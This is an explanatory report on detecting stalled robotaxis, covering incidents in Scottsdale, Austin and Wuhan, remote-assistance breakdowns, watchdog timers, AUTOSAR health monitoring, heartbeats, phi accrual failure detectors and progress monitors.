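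Withdrawing cars may force those already inside the area to cross more dark junctions to leave, and passengers may lose their ride home during an emergency. It is safer to first stop sending cars in, then bring out the ones already there in small groups, parking the rest away from main roads.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wants companies to prove they are ready before they deploy cars at such events. According to EVwire, his proposal includes tests of whether their systems can handle unusually heavy traffic and demand. A useful test would need to include the remote agents as well as the cars. The company could replay the December requests at several times their original rate, remove some agents partway through, and measure how long the slowest answers took.

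## How a stall goes unnoticed

During the San Francisco blackout, the cars' requests at least reached Waymo's queue. In other stalls, no request reaches anyone who can help, and the first person to notice may be a passenger, a driver stuck behind the car or a police officer.

### Where the chain breaks

Getting help to a stalled vehicle takes several steps, each of which can fail in a different way. The vehicle's software has to detect the stall and send a request. An operator then has to open the request, view the current scene, and keep working on the problem until the vehicle moves.

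| What fails | What a bystander sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not recognise the stall | A car that stands as if in traffic, or drives in circles | The car gets no nearer its destination |
| The request does not get out | A stopped car, perhaps with hazard lights flashing | The car's regular messages stop arriving at the operations centre |
| Nobody opens the request | The same stopped car | The age of the oldest unopened request |
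| The operator's screen shows an old picture | A stopped car that the operator describes as moving | The time since the screen last received data from the car |
| Someone accepts the alert and moves on | A stopped car whose rider has heard that help is coming | The car has not moved since someone accepted the alert |

Most of these failures look alike from the street. The company can tell them apart only if it collects all five signals, which come from different places. For example, the age of a request doesn't help when the car never sent one.

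A stall is a borderline case when an operator accepts the alert and then forgets it. The stall is no longer silent, but the car is still stuck. If the alert has reached only a telephone agent who can neither move the car nor send a crew, the stall is still silent.

### Circling a car park

In December 2024, a Waymo car taking Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, to the airport began circling a car park in Scottsdale, Arizona. Johns filmed his call to the company's support staff from inside the moving car, and the story made the news in January 2025. Waymo said the loop had delayed him by just over five minutes and that a software update had since fixed the problem.

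This was a livelock, meaning the software was running and the car was driving, but it was getting no nearer the airport. An alarm for stationary cars would not have gone off. Each lap can also look sensible by itself. For example, a planner might choose an exit, reject it on arrival because of a map error, and choose a route to another exit that leads back around the car park. Waymo has not explained the actual cause in that much detail.

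Johns noticed the problem, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the car's software or an operator had already detected it. An empty car in the same loop would have had no passenger to report it by phone.

### Stuck in a construction site

A rider also had to call for help in Austin, Texas, in early 2026, after a Tesla robotaxi drove into a construction site and could not find a way out. According to Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, the rider asked whether the support agent could see what was happening, and the agent replied, "Oh, I do see this." The car backed up and moved forward for about four minutes before it got out, while workers moved their heavy machines aside.

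The rider is the first person known to have raised the alarm. The agent's answer suggests that the connection was working and that the problem was obvious once someone looked. The car may have sent no request because its software still predicted that it would find a route, or its request may have been waiting in a queue. Tesla's system of assigning cars to operators also made it unlikely that an operator would come across the car by chance.

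The four minutes cover only the escape, and the time the car spent stuck before the call is not public. Yoshida is more concerned with who was driving during the escape. Nobody outside the company knows whether an operator drove the car out or the software did so with advice.

### Lost requests and empty queues

A rider in a stopped car cannot tell whether the car's request for help failed to send or is waiting for an operator. The company needs to know which, because extra staff would help only if requests are waiting. A receipt from the server confirms that the request arrived but not that anyone has read it, so the car would need a second receipt when an operator opens the request.

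Requests can also disappear between the server and the operators, for example when the program that assigns them crashes. The operators then see an empty queue, just as they would on a quiet night. In a large fleet, a long gap between requests suggests a fault. If the cars normally send an average of two requests a minute, at random times, the chance of receiving none for five minutes is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. This check works less well for a small fleet at 4 a.m., when five minutes without a request may be normal.

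### Old pictures and forgotten alerts

A console that keeps displaying the last data it received can hide a stall. If a car was travelling at 30 mph when its connection failed, the screen may still show 30 mph after the car has stopped. Frozen video of an empty street also looks much like live video of one.

In a well-documented case from the electricity industry, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, failed shortly after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003 without warning the operators. As their power lines failed, the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in order. According to the joint US–Canadian investigation, they also discounted outside telephone calls that contradicted their screens. They took more than an hour to realise that the alarms were not working. The software failure was one of several causes of a blackout that left about 50 million people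 without power.

A remote operator could wrongly dismiss a rider's report that the car is stuck because the screen shows it moving. The operator should believe the rider until they have confirmed that the screen is up to date.

A more ordinary cause is a forgotten alert. An operator accepts it, intends to come back to it, and then opens a more urgent request. Colleagues see that someone has taken the alert and leave it alone. If the software records only that the alert was accepted, the company's statistics will show a fast response even though the car is still blocking the road.

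### When the alarm fails with the vehicle

In a *common-cause failure*, one fault disables several parts that engineers had assumed would fail independently. If a car and its alarm both depend on the same server, a server fault stops the car and disables the alarm. FirstEnergy had a backup server for its alarm software, but when the main server failed, the backup took over the same stalled program and failed 13 minutes later.

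Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a car's normal connection and its backup alarm each have a chance *p* of failing, and that *p* is 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are down together with a chance of *p*², or one in a million. Reliability engineers account for shared causes with a *beta factor*, β, which is the fraction of failures that affect both parts:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

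If β is 10%, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times as high. Nearly all of that chance comes from the first term, so adding a third alarm that depends on the same server would hardly help.

An alarm's average reliability can also be misleading. An alarm that depends on a server may work 99.9% of the time because the server does, yet miss every stall that a server outage causes.

Two systems may share a dependency that is not obvious. SIM cards from two mobile operators may depend on the same power supply at a mast, and two servers may receive the same faulty update. An emergency line may rely on the same staff as ordinary customer service. An engineer can look for these shared dependencies by listing everything an alert needs to reach a person and comparing that list with everything that can stop the cars. The engineer can also switch off a server during a test to see whether anyone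 gets an alert.

In Wuhan, the alarm that worked was a rider's call to the police from their own phone, which shares very little with the car's systems.

### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan, China. Zhang (2026) reported in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* that their hazard lights flashed while other drivers steered around them. The police emergency line began to receive calls about the cars around 8:57 p.m.

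At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer's video statement in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The share of the fleet is uncertain. An AI-generated digest in Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 in late 2024, while 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400. One hundred cars would be about 10% of the larger figure and 25% of the smaller, but neither shows how many cars were on the road that night.

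The public began to call at 8:57 p.m., but some cars had probably stopped earlier. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a passenger surnamed Zhou said that she got in at about 8:30 and that the car stopped a little over ten minutes later. During the ride, it had repeatedly warned her of a problem and advised her not to open the door. It stopped on an elevated road, where she was afraid to get out. She tried the in-car emergency contact and the app for a long time before someone answered and promised to send a specialist. Nobody came in an hour and a half. Passing traffic police eventually helped her leave, and she still had to pay the full fare.

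Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, with lorries passing on both sides. A video he gave to City News Service shows his calls to the number on the rear-seat screen cutting off automatically. He reached an agent on the company's public hotline, who promised a specialist. After waiting nearly an hour, he called the police. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated voice message blamed a "network issue" about half an hour after the car stopped. The app still showed the trip as active.

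HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* reported that Lu's car drove itself to the shoulder after almost two hours. Lu told Wang that the car moved there only after the in-car emergency system responded. He still didn't dare to get out. Officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m. and took Lu off the road.

Some emergency calls got through. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a rider who saw an on-screen message promising staff within five minutes. After ten minutes, the rider pressed the emergency button in the ceiling, and an agent answered in a little over ten seconds. The agent blamed a network fault, offered a refund and said the rider could leave. The door opened normally. In contrast, a rider in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) had to call customer service more than 20 times to get an answer.

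The difference between these riders suggests that the emergency lines were overloaded or had only partly failed. It does not show which, because a call centre with no free lines and a faulty telephone server might both drop calls automatically.

The police reported no injuries, and riders could open the car doors. But some hesitated to step into fast traffic, and videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, according to Wang.

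### Who noticed the Wuhan stalls

In at least some cases the cars' software detected the problem first, since it put warnings on the screens before or soon after the cars stopped. Riders and other drivers noticed next, and their calls alerted the police. Nobody has published when staff at Baidu's operations centre noticed, or whether the cars' requests reached them.

The company's telephone staff apparently could not see the whole fleet. An agent told City News Service that they knew of no widespread fault and could look into a case only with the vehicle's number. The agent may have had instructions not to discuss the outage. But if staff could see only one car at a time, each would have treated a citywide failure as a single rider's problem.

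The clearest evidence of where the response failed is that the promised specialists did not arrive. At least two riders reached a person, but their cars remained on the road. With 100 cars spread over a large city, the company may have had too few people to send. The app's "active" label was technically correct because the trips had not ended, but anyone following a trip from home would have seen no sign of trouble.

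### No official cause

The police's preliminary finding was "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars, the servers or the connection between them.

The press has offered more specific explanations. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a communication failure between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Industry insiders quoted by HK01 thought an unexpected event had triggered an automatic safety check. 凤凰网科技 called the incident a cloud system failure. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a self-published commentary by 数智研究社, states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy, but it names no investigator or document. These explanations are compatible because a lost connection could trigger a safety check that stops the car.

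Some evidence suggests a connection or server fault. Many cars stopped at about the same time, customer service blamed the network, and Lu's car could still drive to the shoulder. But a faulty software update or bad map data could also stop many cars at once, and "network issue" is a convenient explanation to give a customer. A general failure of the mobile network is unlikely because riders could call the police on their own phones. A complete failure of the central servers is also less likely if most of the fleet kept driving.

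If the press explanation is right, the Wuhan incident was a common-cause failure. The same fault would have stopped the cars, prevented operators from moving them, and perhaps cut off the riders' emergency calls.

On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. They had not done so by early September, according to FintecDaily, and Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

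### What China did next

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month, China stopped issuing new licences for highly automated vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Three government agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their operations fully and improve safety monitoring.

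The review finished in late June, and licensing resumed gradually in some cities, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Wuhan residents saw Apollo Go cars, some with safety drivers, on the streets again from early July. By 3 August, people could order rides in three districts. The reopened areas were mainly on the outskirts, away from the busiest roads. In one district, some users ordered a car but waited a long time without getting one.

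On 18 August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its booking app. According to FintecDaily, the notice now lists network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks, which riders accept when they order a car. In it, Apollo Go warns riders that an outage can happen again, but the notice does not help them reach anyone during one.

China also approved a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems on 30 July, to take effect on 1 July 2027. It sets requirements for when and how a vehicle carries out its minimal-risk strategy, according to 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). Work on the standard had begun in 2025, so it was not simply a reaction to Wuhan. Baidu's self-driving subsidiary helped draft it, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

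According to a commentary by 王 (2026), *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, the June draft required the ADS to handle a lost connection by itself, for example with a safe stop, and not to depend on remote assistance for the driving task. Whether such a rule would have changed the outcome in Wuhan depends on what counts as a safe stop. If the press explanation is correct, the cars did stop by themselves when they lost contact, but in live traffic lanes. Zhu told Wang that they should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Even that would have left riders waiting beside an elevated highway until someone noticed them.

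## Watchdogs and heartbeats

Watchdogs monitor the software inside a car, and heartbeats monitor its connection to the operations centre. Both can check for an expected signal many times a second and treat its absence as a sign of failure. They can therefore detect a crashed program or a lost connection long before a rider reaches customer service. However, a signal can be missing for harmless reasons, and a program can keep sending signals while doing no useful work.

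### The watchdog timer

A hardware watchdog is a countdown timer. Working software keeps resetting it before it reaches zero, which engineers call "petting" the watchdog. If the software hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a fixed reaction, usually a restart of the processor. The circuit can be very simple because it does not have to diagnose the fault. According to documentation from the Linux project CentOS, an external watchdog can react even when the system it watches is unresponsive.

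A simple timeout detects software that has stopped, but not software that resets the timer too often. Suppose the timer runs for 100 milliseconds (ms) and the software normally resets it every 50 ms. If a fault traps the program in a short loop that contains the reset instruction, the program may reset the timer thousands of times a second, and the timer never reaches zero. A *window watchdog* also sets a minimum time between resets. With a window of 40 to 60 ms, a reset after 1 ms triggers the same reaction as a missing one.

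AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers, publishes common standards for vehicle software. Its *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2025) also covers a stricter type, the question-answer watchdog. The watchdog sends a random number, and the monitoring software calculates an answer from that number and the results of its own checks. The answer must be correct and arrive in time, so a program that keeps repeating one value will fail.

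A watchdog also has to be independent of the processor it monitors. Many processors have a built-in watchdog, but AUTOSAR warns that a watchdog using the processor's own clock may not detect a hang. An external watchdog with its own clock avoids this common-cause failure.

### Three checks on running software

A driving computer runs many programs, and a single timer cannot show whether each one is working properly. In AUTOSAR, programs therefore report when they reach certain points in their code, called *checkpoints*. A health monitor applies three checks to these reports.

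*Alive supervision* counts how often a program reaches a checkpoint. A program that finds objects in ten camera images a second might have to report between 9 and 11 times a second. *Deadline supervision* measures the time between two checkpoints, and might allow the same program at most 80 ms from receiving an image to publishing the objects in it. If the program worked on several images at once, it could publish ten results a second, each 400 ms after its image arrived, and it would pass the alive check but miss every deadline. *Logical supervision* checks that the steps happen in the right order, so it would catch a program that published its results on time but skipped a step.

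Engineers can set tolerances so that one missed report does not trigger a reaction. AUTOSAR still marks these requirements as drafts, but the checks are well established. Window watchdogs and the deadline and logical checks were added to an earlier standard in 2010, according to the change history in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020). Eclipse S-CORE's *Health Monitor* describes an open-source vehicle platform that uses the same three checks.

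*Runtime verification* generalises the idea. An engineer writes a rule in formal logic, and a tool turns it into a monitor, a program that tests the rule while the system runs. As with stalled cars, the monitor can report a violation only if the rule includes a deadline, as in "every image leads to a list of objects within 80 ms".

### From a failed check to a restart

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Platform Health Management* (2025) describes what should happen after a check fails. The health manager ignores brief failures within a set tolerance. If the failure persists, the health manager notifies the state manager, a program that can switch the affected functions to another mode or restart them. If the state manager does not acknowledge the notice within a set time, or reports that it cannot handle the fault, the health manager triggers the hardware watchdog.

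The same watchdog also monitors the health manager, which must keep sending it heartbeats. If the health manager crashes, the heartbeats stop and the watchdog restarts the machine.

AUTOSAR treats this restart as a last resort because it interrupts every function on the machine. A car travelling at 35 mph would cover about 47 m during a three-second restart, so another computer must be able to take over. The health-monitoring requirements include a case in which a health signal activates the backup channel of an automated driving system after the main channel fails.

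According to the specification, a restart can also end programs before they have time to save an error record. The specification suggests checking at the next start-up whether the watchdog caused the restart, and logging the error then. A remote operations centre would benefit from receiving this log, because a car that restarts five times in an evening can look healthy whenever an operator opens its page.

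### Heartbeats between the car and the centre

Waymo and its competitors do not publish their driving software, but Autoware, a system for automated driving, is open source. According to Autoware's *Heartbeat*, the vehicle software sends ten heartbeats a second to connected applications, such as an operator's console. Each heartbeat contains a time stamp and a sequence number that let the application detect delayed, lost or misordered messages.

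These heartbeats show only that messages can travel from the car to the console. If the link fails in the other direction, the console still shows the car as healthy, even though the car cannot receive an operator's answer. For manual control, Autoware therefore has the application send its own heartbeat to the vehicle.

The part of Autoware that passes commands to the vehicle has separate heartbeat timeouts for emergencies inside the system and for an external emergency stop. A setting determines whether it checks the external heartbeat. Fleet operators who use Autoware should test that this check is active, because a car with it switched off would behave normally until the connection failed.

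If the car and the centre send separate streams of heartbeats, the sender may not detect a failure in one direction. When the link from the centre fails, the car stops receiving heartbeats, but the centre still receives the car's. One solution is to include in each heartbeat the number of the last one received from the other side. A request-and-reply system has a similar effect, because replies arrive only if both directions work. The software toolkit described in Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* sends a request every second by default and counts only the replies.

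### Crashed or just slow?

Suppose an operations centre declares a car's software dead after ten seconds without a heartbeat. If there is no limit on how long a message can take, the missing heartbeat might still arrive in the eleventh second. Until then, the centre has received the same messages whether the software has crashed or the network is slow, so no program could tell the two cases apart. A one-minute timeout would have the same problem.

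Computer scientists call a system with no limits on message delay, clock drift or processing time *asynchronous*. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic program can guarantee agreement between computers in such a system if even one of them might crash. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, published in 1996, found a way around this result. They added a *failure detector*, a component that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed, and they allowed it to make mistakes. They described its quality by two properties:

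- *Completeness* means that the detector eventually suspects every process that really has crashed.
- *Accuracy* limits how often, or for how long, it suspects processes that are still working.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A detector that always suspects every car is complete, and one that never suspects any car raises no false alarms, but neither is useful to an operator.

Chandra and Toueg showed that computers can agree on a value even with a poor crash detector, as long as a majority of them keep working. Some working computer must eventually suspect each crashed one permanently, and at least one working computer must eventually be free of suspicion. The detector may keep wrongly suspecting all the other working computers forever. Such a detector would be useless for a fleet, since it could meet these requirements while raising false alarms about every car but one.

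They also outlined a practical design in which each process regularly sends an "is-alive" message, and a receiver that waits too long for one adds the sender to its list of suspects. If a message then arrives, the receiver removes the sender from the list and allows it more time in future. If delays have a fixed limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop. However, a few long tunnels could leave a car with a timeout of several minutes, even after it returns to streets with good coverage.

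In Chandra and Toueg's model, a bad detector can prevent progress (a loss of liveness) but cannot make the computers reach contradictory decisions (a loss of safety). Remote supervision should meet the same standard, so that a false suspicion can waste an operator's time but never cause a dangerous manoeuvre. A car that brakes in a live lane whenever it suspects the connection has failed does not meet this standard.

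### Fast detection or few false alarms

The designer has to choose a timeout even if delays are usually short. If a car's software crashes just after sending a heartbeat, the centre detects the crash only after the full timeout plus the time the last message took to arrive. A shorter timeout reduces this delay but causes more false alarms when messages are late.

Sending heartbeats more often speeds up crash detection only up to a point. In *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004) argue informally that the interval between heartbeats should be about as long as a message takes to arrive. A much shorter interval adds traffic for little gain, because the travel time then dominates the detection time. When the interval is much longer than the travel time, it determines how quickly the system detects a crash. By this rule, Autoware's ten heartbeats a second would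 suit a network with a delay of about 100 ms.

The best timeout also depends on what happens when it expires. A false alarm hardly matters if it only marks a car as uncertain on a map. Sending a crew across the city is expensive, which justifies a longer wait. If a detector reports only "alive" or "dead", both responses must use the same timeout.

### The phi accrual detector

Hayashibara and colleagues' detector produces a level of suspicion, phi (φ), which rises as the silence continues. The receiver records the intervals between recent heartbeats and estimates how they vary. If the last heartbeat arrived *t* seconds ago,

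φ = −log₁₀ P(the next heartbeat takes longer than *t*).

Each one-point increase in φ means that a working sender is ten times less likely to leave such a long interval between heartbeats. At φ = 1, one in ten of its intervals would be that long, and at φ = 3, one in a thousand.

Suppose the intervals between heartbeats follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 s and a standard deviation of 0.1 s. A silence of 1.3 s is then three standard deviations longer than average. The chance of a longer interval is 0.00135, and −log₁₀ 0.00135 is about 2.9.

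| Time since last heartbeat | Chance of a longer interval | φ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 s | 50% | 0.3 |
| 1.1 s | 16% | 0.8 |
| 1.2 s | 2.3% | 1.6 |
| 1.3 s | 0.13% | 2.9 |
| 1.4 s | 0.003% | 4.5 |
| 1.5 s | 0.00003% | 6.5 |

Different actions can have different thresholds. In an example from the paper, a master computer distributes jobs to workers. At a low φ it stops sending new jobs to a silent worker, at a moderate φ it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high φ it removes the worker from its list. A robotaxi company could similarly stop assigning new trips to a silent car, then alert an operator, and finally send a crew.

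It is easy to misread φ as the probability of a crash. It measures how unusual the silence would be if the sender were working, and the probability that it has actually crashed also depends on how common crashes are. Suppose that the software has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing between two heartbeats. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a crash after 1.3 s of silence is only

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.00135) ≈ 0.0007,

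or less than one in a thousand. After 1.5 s it is about 78%.

A small error rate per heartbeat can also produce many false suspicions. At one heartbeat a second, a threshold of 3 gives 86 false suspicions per car per day. A threshold of 6 reduces this to about one per car every 12 days, but a fleet of 3,000 cars would still produce about 260 a day.

### When delays are not normal

In the example, raising the threshold from 3 to 6 delays detection by only 0.17 s and makes false suspicions a thousand times rarer. This result is unrealistic for a mobile network, where very long gaps between heartbeats are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

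Hayashibara and colleagues tested their detector over the internet for a week, with a computer in Switzerland sending about ten heartbeats a second to one in Japan. Neither computer failed, so the detector was wrong whenever it suspected a failure. Of 5,845,712 heartbeats, about 0.4% never arrived. The losses came in bursts, the longest of which lasted about two minutes and included 1,093 consecutive heartbeats.

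The sender was very regular, but the intervals at the receiver had a mean of 103.9 ms and a standard deviation of 104.1 ms. A normal distribution with these values would make about 16% of the intervals negative, which is impossible. It would also give the two-minute gap a φ of more than 250,000, although the sender was working the whole time.

The detector calculated its values from a sliding window of the last 1,000 heartbeats, so it could adapt to changing conditions, but its thresholds still did not match the error rates they were meant to represent. If the normal distribution had been correct, a threshold of 8 would have caused one false suspicion in 100 million heartbeats, or about one every four months. In the test, a single lost heartbeat could trigger suspicion at that threshold. Raising the threshold from 8 to 12 markedly reduced the error rate because the detector began to tolerate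 single losses, but detection time increased sharply at thresholds above 10 or 11.

A distribution with a longer tail gives more cautious results. If intervals follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the chance of waiting longer than *t* is e^(−t/μ), and

φ = t / (μ ln 10) ≈ 0.43 t/μ.

With a mean of 1 s, φ reaches 5 after about 11.5 s, compared with 1.4 s for the normal distribution in the earlier example. A University of Illinois lecture slide, *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra*, gives a practical detection time of 10 to 15 seconds for a threshold of 5 in Cassandra, a distributed database. A threshold copied from one system to another can therefore result in a very different detection time.

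Even a window of 1,000 intervals contains almost no direct evidence about events rarer than one in a thousand, so any φ well above 3 depends mainly on the assumed shape of the distribution. The gaps between a car's heartbeats also depend on location. If other robotaxis usually lose contact for 40 seconds in a certain tunnel, a silence of 30 seconds there is ordinary, even if the car's own last 1,000 heartbeats all arrived on time. An operations centre with enough traffic could keep separate records for such places.

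Adapting to the network can also delay detection. *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, from the documentation of Hazelcast, another distributed data system, explains that the detector waits longer before suspecting a machine when the network becomes slow or unreliable. If the standard deviation in the earlier example rose from 0.1 to 0.3 s, φ after 1.5 s would drop from 6.5 to 1.3. With a slowly failing modem, the wait before anyone investigated the car would therefore keep growing. A fixed maximum silence, applied whatever the value of φ, would limit this wait.

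### Heartbeats from a car that is stuck

Even a perfect failure detector can show only whether the sender is still sending. The table below lists some possible faults and the checks that could reveal them.

| Fault | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The processor hangs | External watchdog |
| A program gets caught in a very fast loop | Window watchdog or alive supervision |
| Object detection takes 400 ms instead of 80 ms | Deadline supervision |
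| The planner skips a required step | Logical supervision |
| The mobile connection fails | Heartbeat |
| The planner keeps choosing "wait" behind a road marking | None of these |

In the last case, every program runs on time and in the right order. The planner receives new images, calculates a plan and sends a valid command for the car to stay where it is, perhaps ten times a second. The car's heartbeats reach the operations centre without a gap. Detecting that the car is stuck requires a progress monitor, which checks whether it is getting nearer its destination.

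Some systems separate the heartbeat from reports on the software's condition. Autoware's *System monitoring* distinguishes heartbeats, which check communication, from diagnostics, which give an error level for each functional unit. The Android Open Source Project's *Health monitoring*, which covers vehicle software, describes one value that shows whether all required services are alive and another that shows whether the monitored services are healthy and sending heartbeats on time. This separation helps when a program detects its own fault, but not in the road marking case, where the software has detected no error.

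### Design rules

The heartbeat should come from the loop that does the work, because a separate thread (a part of the program that runs in parallel) can keep sending it after the main loop has frozen. Its position within the loop also matters. Autoware's programming guide shows a control function that runs at regular intervals and, if an input is missing, returns early and tries again in the next period. A heartbeat sent at the start of this function would continue even if the input never arrived and the function never produced a command, while one sent after the command would stop when the commands stopped.

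Each heartbeat needs a counter and a time stamp, because otherwise a network device that keeps repeating an old message could make a car that has stopped sending heartbeats appear to be working. Autoware's counter normally returns to zero after 65,535, which takes about 1 hour and 49 minutes at ten heartbeats a second. A return to zero from a lower number, such as 12,000, suggests that the software has restarted. A time stamp shows a message's age only if the clocks in the car and the centre agree. Even if they do not, a growing difference between sending and arrival times can reveal a growing delay, provided that neither clock drifts much.

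A watchdog should share as little as possible with the system it monitors. In the car, that means a separate clock and preferably a separate chip and power supply. At the operations centre, the program that checks for missing heartbeats should not run on the server that assigns requests to operators.

The watchdog itself also needs monitoring. AUTOSAR describes the system-wide health monitor as a single point of failure and recommends redundancy. It also requires the monitors to exchange regular messages, which double as heartbeats, so that each can detect when another has failed. In Eclipse S-CORE, the launch manager supervises the health monitor, but only with the alive check, so it would not detect a monitor that reported on schedule while making wrong decisions.

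A chain of monitors watching other monitors has to end somewhere, so the last one should be simple enough to test completely. In a car, the last monitor can be the hardware timer. For an operations centre, it can be a small program, run at another site, that calls a supervisor if the main monitor stops reporting. The company can test the whole chain by switching off a parked car's heartbeat without warning the staff and measuring how long it takes someone to ask about it.

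## Telling a stalled vehicle from one that is waiting or slow

A car that stops because it has mistaken a road marking for the back of a queue still passes every watchdog check and sends its heartbeats on time. To detect the stall, a monitor needs evidence of whether the car is getting nearer its destination, why it has stopped and what the traffic around it is doing. Each kind of evidence can be misleading, so a company has to combine several kinds and decide how sure it must be before it interrupts an operator.

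Much of the published detail comes from patents, including several held by Google, Waymo, Zoox and Nissan. A patent describes a design, but it does not show that any car on the road uses it or that the design works well.

### Distance gained

The simplest progress monitor checks whether a vehicle has moved. Nav2, an open-source navigation system for mobile robots, includes a small example in *simple_progress_checker.cpp*. The checker stores the robot's position as a baseline and starts a clock. Once the robot is more than 0.5 m from the baseline, the checker stores the new position and restarts the clock. If the robot takes more than 10 seconds to get that far, the checker reports a failure. Users can change both values.

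This check measures the robot's straight-line distance from the last baseline, in any direction. It does not use the goal, although Nav2's *Class SimpleProgressChecker* describes it as a check that the robot is "actually progressing towards a goal". A robot that shuttles back and forth over 0.6 m can therefore pass forever, while one that shuttles over 0.4 m fails. The Waymo car that circled a car park in Scottsdale would also have passed. A second version, described in Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker*, also accepts a turn of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) as progress. This helps a robot that has to turn on the spot before it sets off, but a robot that keeps spinning also passes.

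On a road, the default settings would report a failure at most red lights. They could also miss a stationary car if errors in its measured position exceeded half a metre.

Remaining distance along the route is a better measure of progress for a car. The monitor records the shortest remaining distance so far and counts progress only when the car gets below it. A car driving in circles gets nearer its destination on one part of each lap and further away on the rest, so it sets no new minimums after the first lap.

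A detour can make a moving car look stalled by this measure. If a closed road forces a car to turn back, its remaining distance might jump from 2 km to 3 km, and it would have to drive more than 1 km before it set a new minimum. The monitor can reset the minimum whenever the route changes, but then a car whose planner kept choosing new routes would never fail the check. One solution is to allow only a few route changes before the monitor raises an alert.

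### Repeated positions and plans

Repetition is another sign of a livelock. A monitor can record the car's position, heading and chosen plan every few seconds and look for combinations that recur. It has to round the values, for example to 5 m and 30 degrees, because no two laps of a car park match exactly. Some repetition is deliberate. For example, a robotaxi may drive around the block while its passenger walks to the kerb. The monitor therefore has to check whether the car has a reason to circle.

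Different cars can also get stuck in the same place. Fox LA's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reports that, over several days, witnesses filmed Waymo cars that stopped while trying to turn right at one junction in Culver City, California. A monitor that looked at one trip at a time would treat each car as an isolated case. If the company pooled its records by location, it would have strong reason to suspect a stall as soon as a third car stopped there.

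### The freezing robot problem

A planner can also stop a vehicle because it finds no path that it classifies as safe. Robotics researchers call this the *freezing robot problem*. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition, in which the problem arises when the surroundings become so complex that "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe". The robot then stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

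One cause is that uncertainty about other people's movements grows quickly. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres per second and might turn in any direction could be anywhere within 4.2 metres after three seconds. If two such people stood in a 12-metre-wide street, one 2 metres from each kerb, a planner that avoided everywhere they might reach in that time would have no path past them.

Better prediction is not enough to keep a robot from freezing, according to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018). Even a robot that knew everyone's exact path would choose a highly evasive route if it did not expect people to make room for it. *Frozone* (2020) describes a way to avoid some freezing, in which the robot tracks pedestrians, predicts which of them could cause it to freeze, and steers away from the area they are likely to occupy. The method is for crowds of up to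 one person per square metre. In denser crowds, a robot can hardly avoid freezing unless people cooperate.

Freezing is hard to detect because each decision to stop can have a valid reason. A car outside a stadium stops for one pedestrian after another, and no single reason lasts long. The car is technically waiting, because the crowd will eventually thin out, but the wait could last an hour. A monitor can catch this by measuring the total time without progress, regardless of the reason for each stop.

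### The reason for stopping

In a patent granted to Google, Herbach and Fairfield (2015), in *Detecting that an autonomous vehicle is in a stuck condition*, explain why a single timer works badly. A limit of 5 seconds would produce alerts at traffic lights and in stop-and-go traffic. With a limit of 600 seconds, a car could wait ten minutes behind a double-parked car on an otherwise empty street. They propose a timer that depends on why the car has stopped:

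1. The car checks that its speed is below a threshold, such as 3 metres per second, and is not increasing.
2. If it has detected a traffic light or sign, or is waiting for input from a user, it does not count as stuck.
3. Otherwise, it identifies the cause and starts a timer. In their example, the timer runs for 8 seconds for a vehicle, 12 for an unknown object and 18 for a pedestrian.
4. When the timer runs out, the car checks whether the same cause is still holding it up. If so, it asks for help.

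If several causes of delay overlap, the car can run a timer for each and send a request when any timer runs out. It can cancel the request if it starts moving again. The time limits can also vary by location, day and hour, because schools and stadiums cause delays at predictable times. The inventors present these limits as examples rather than measurements.

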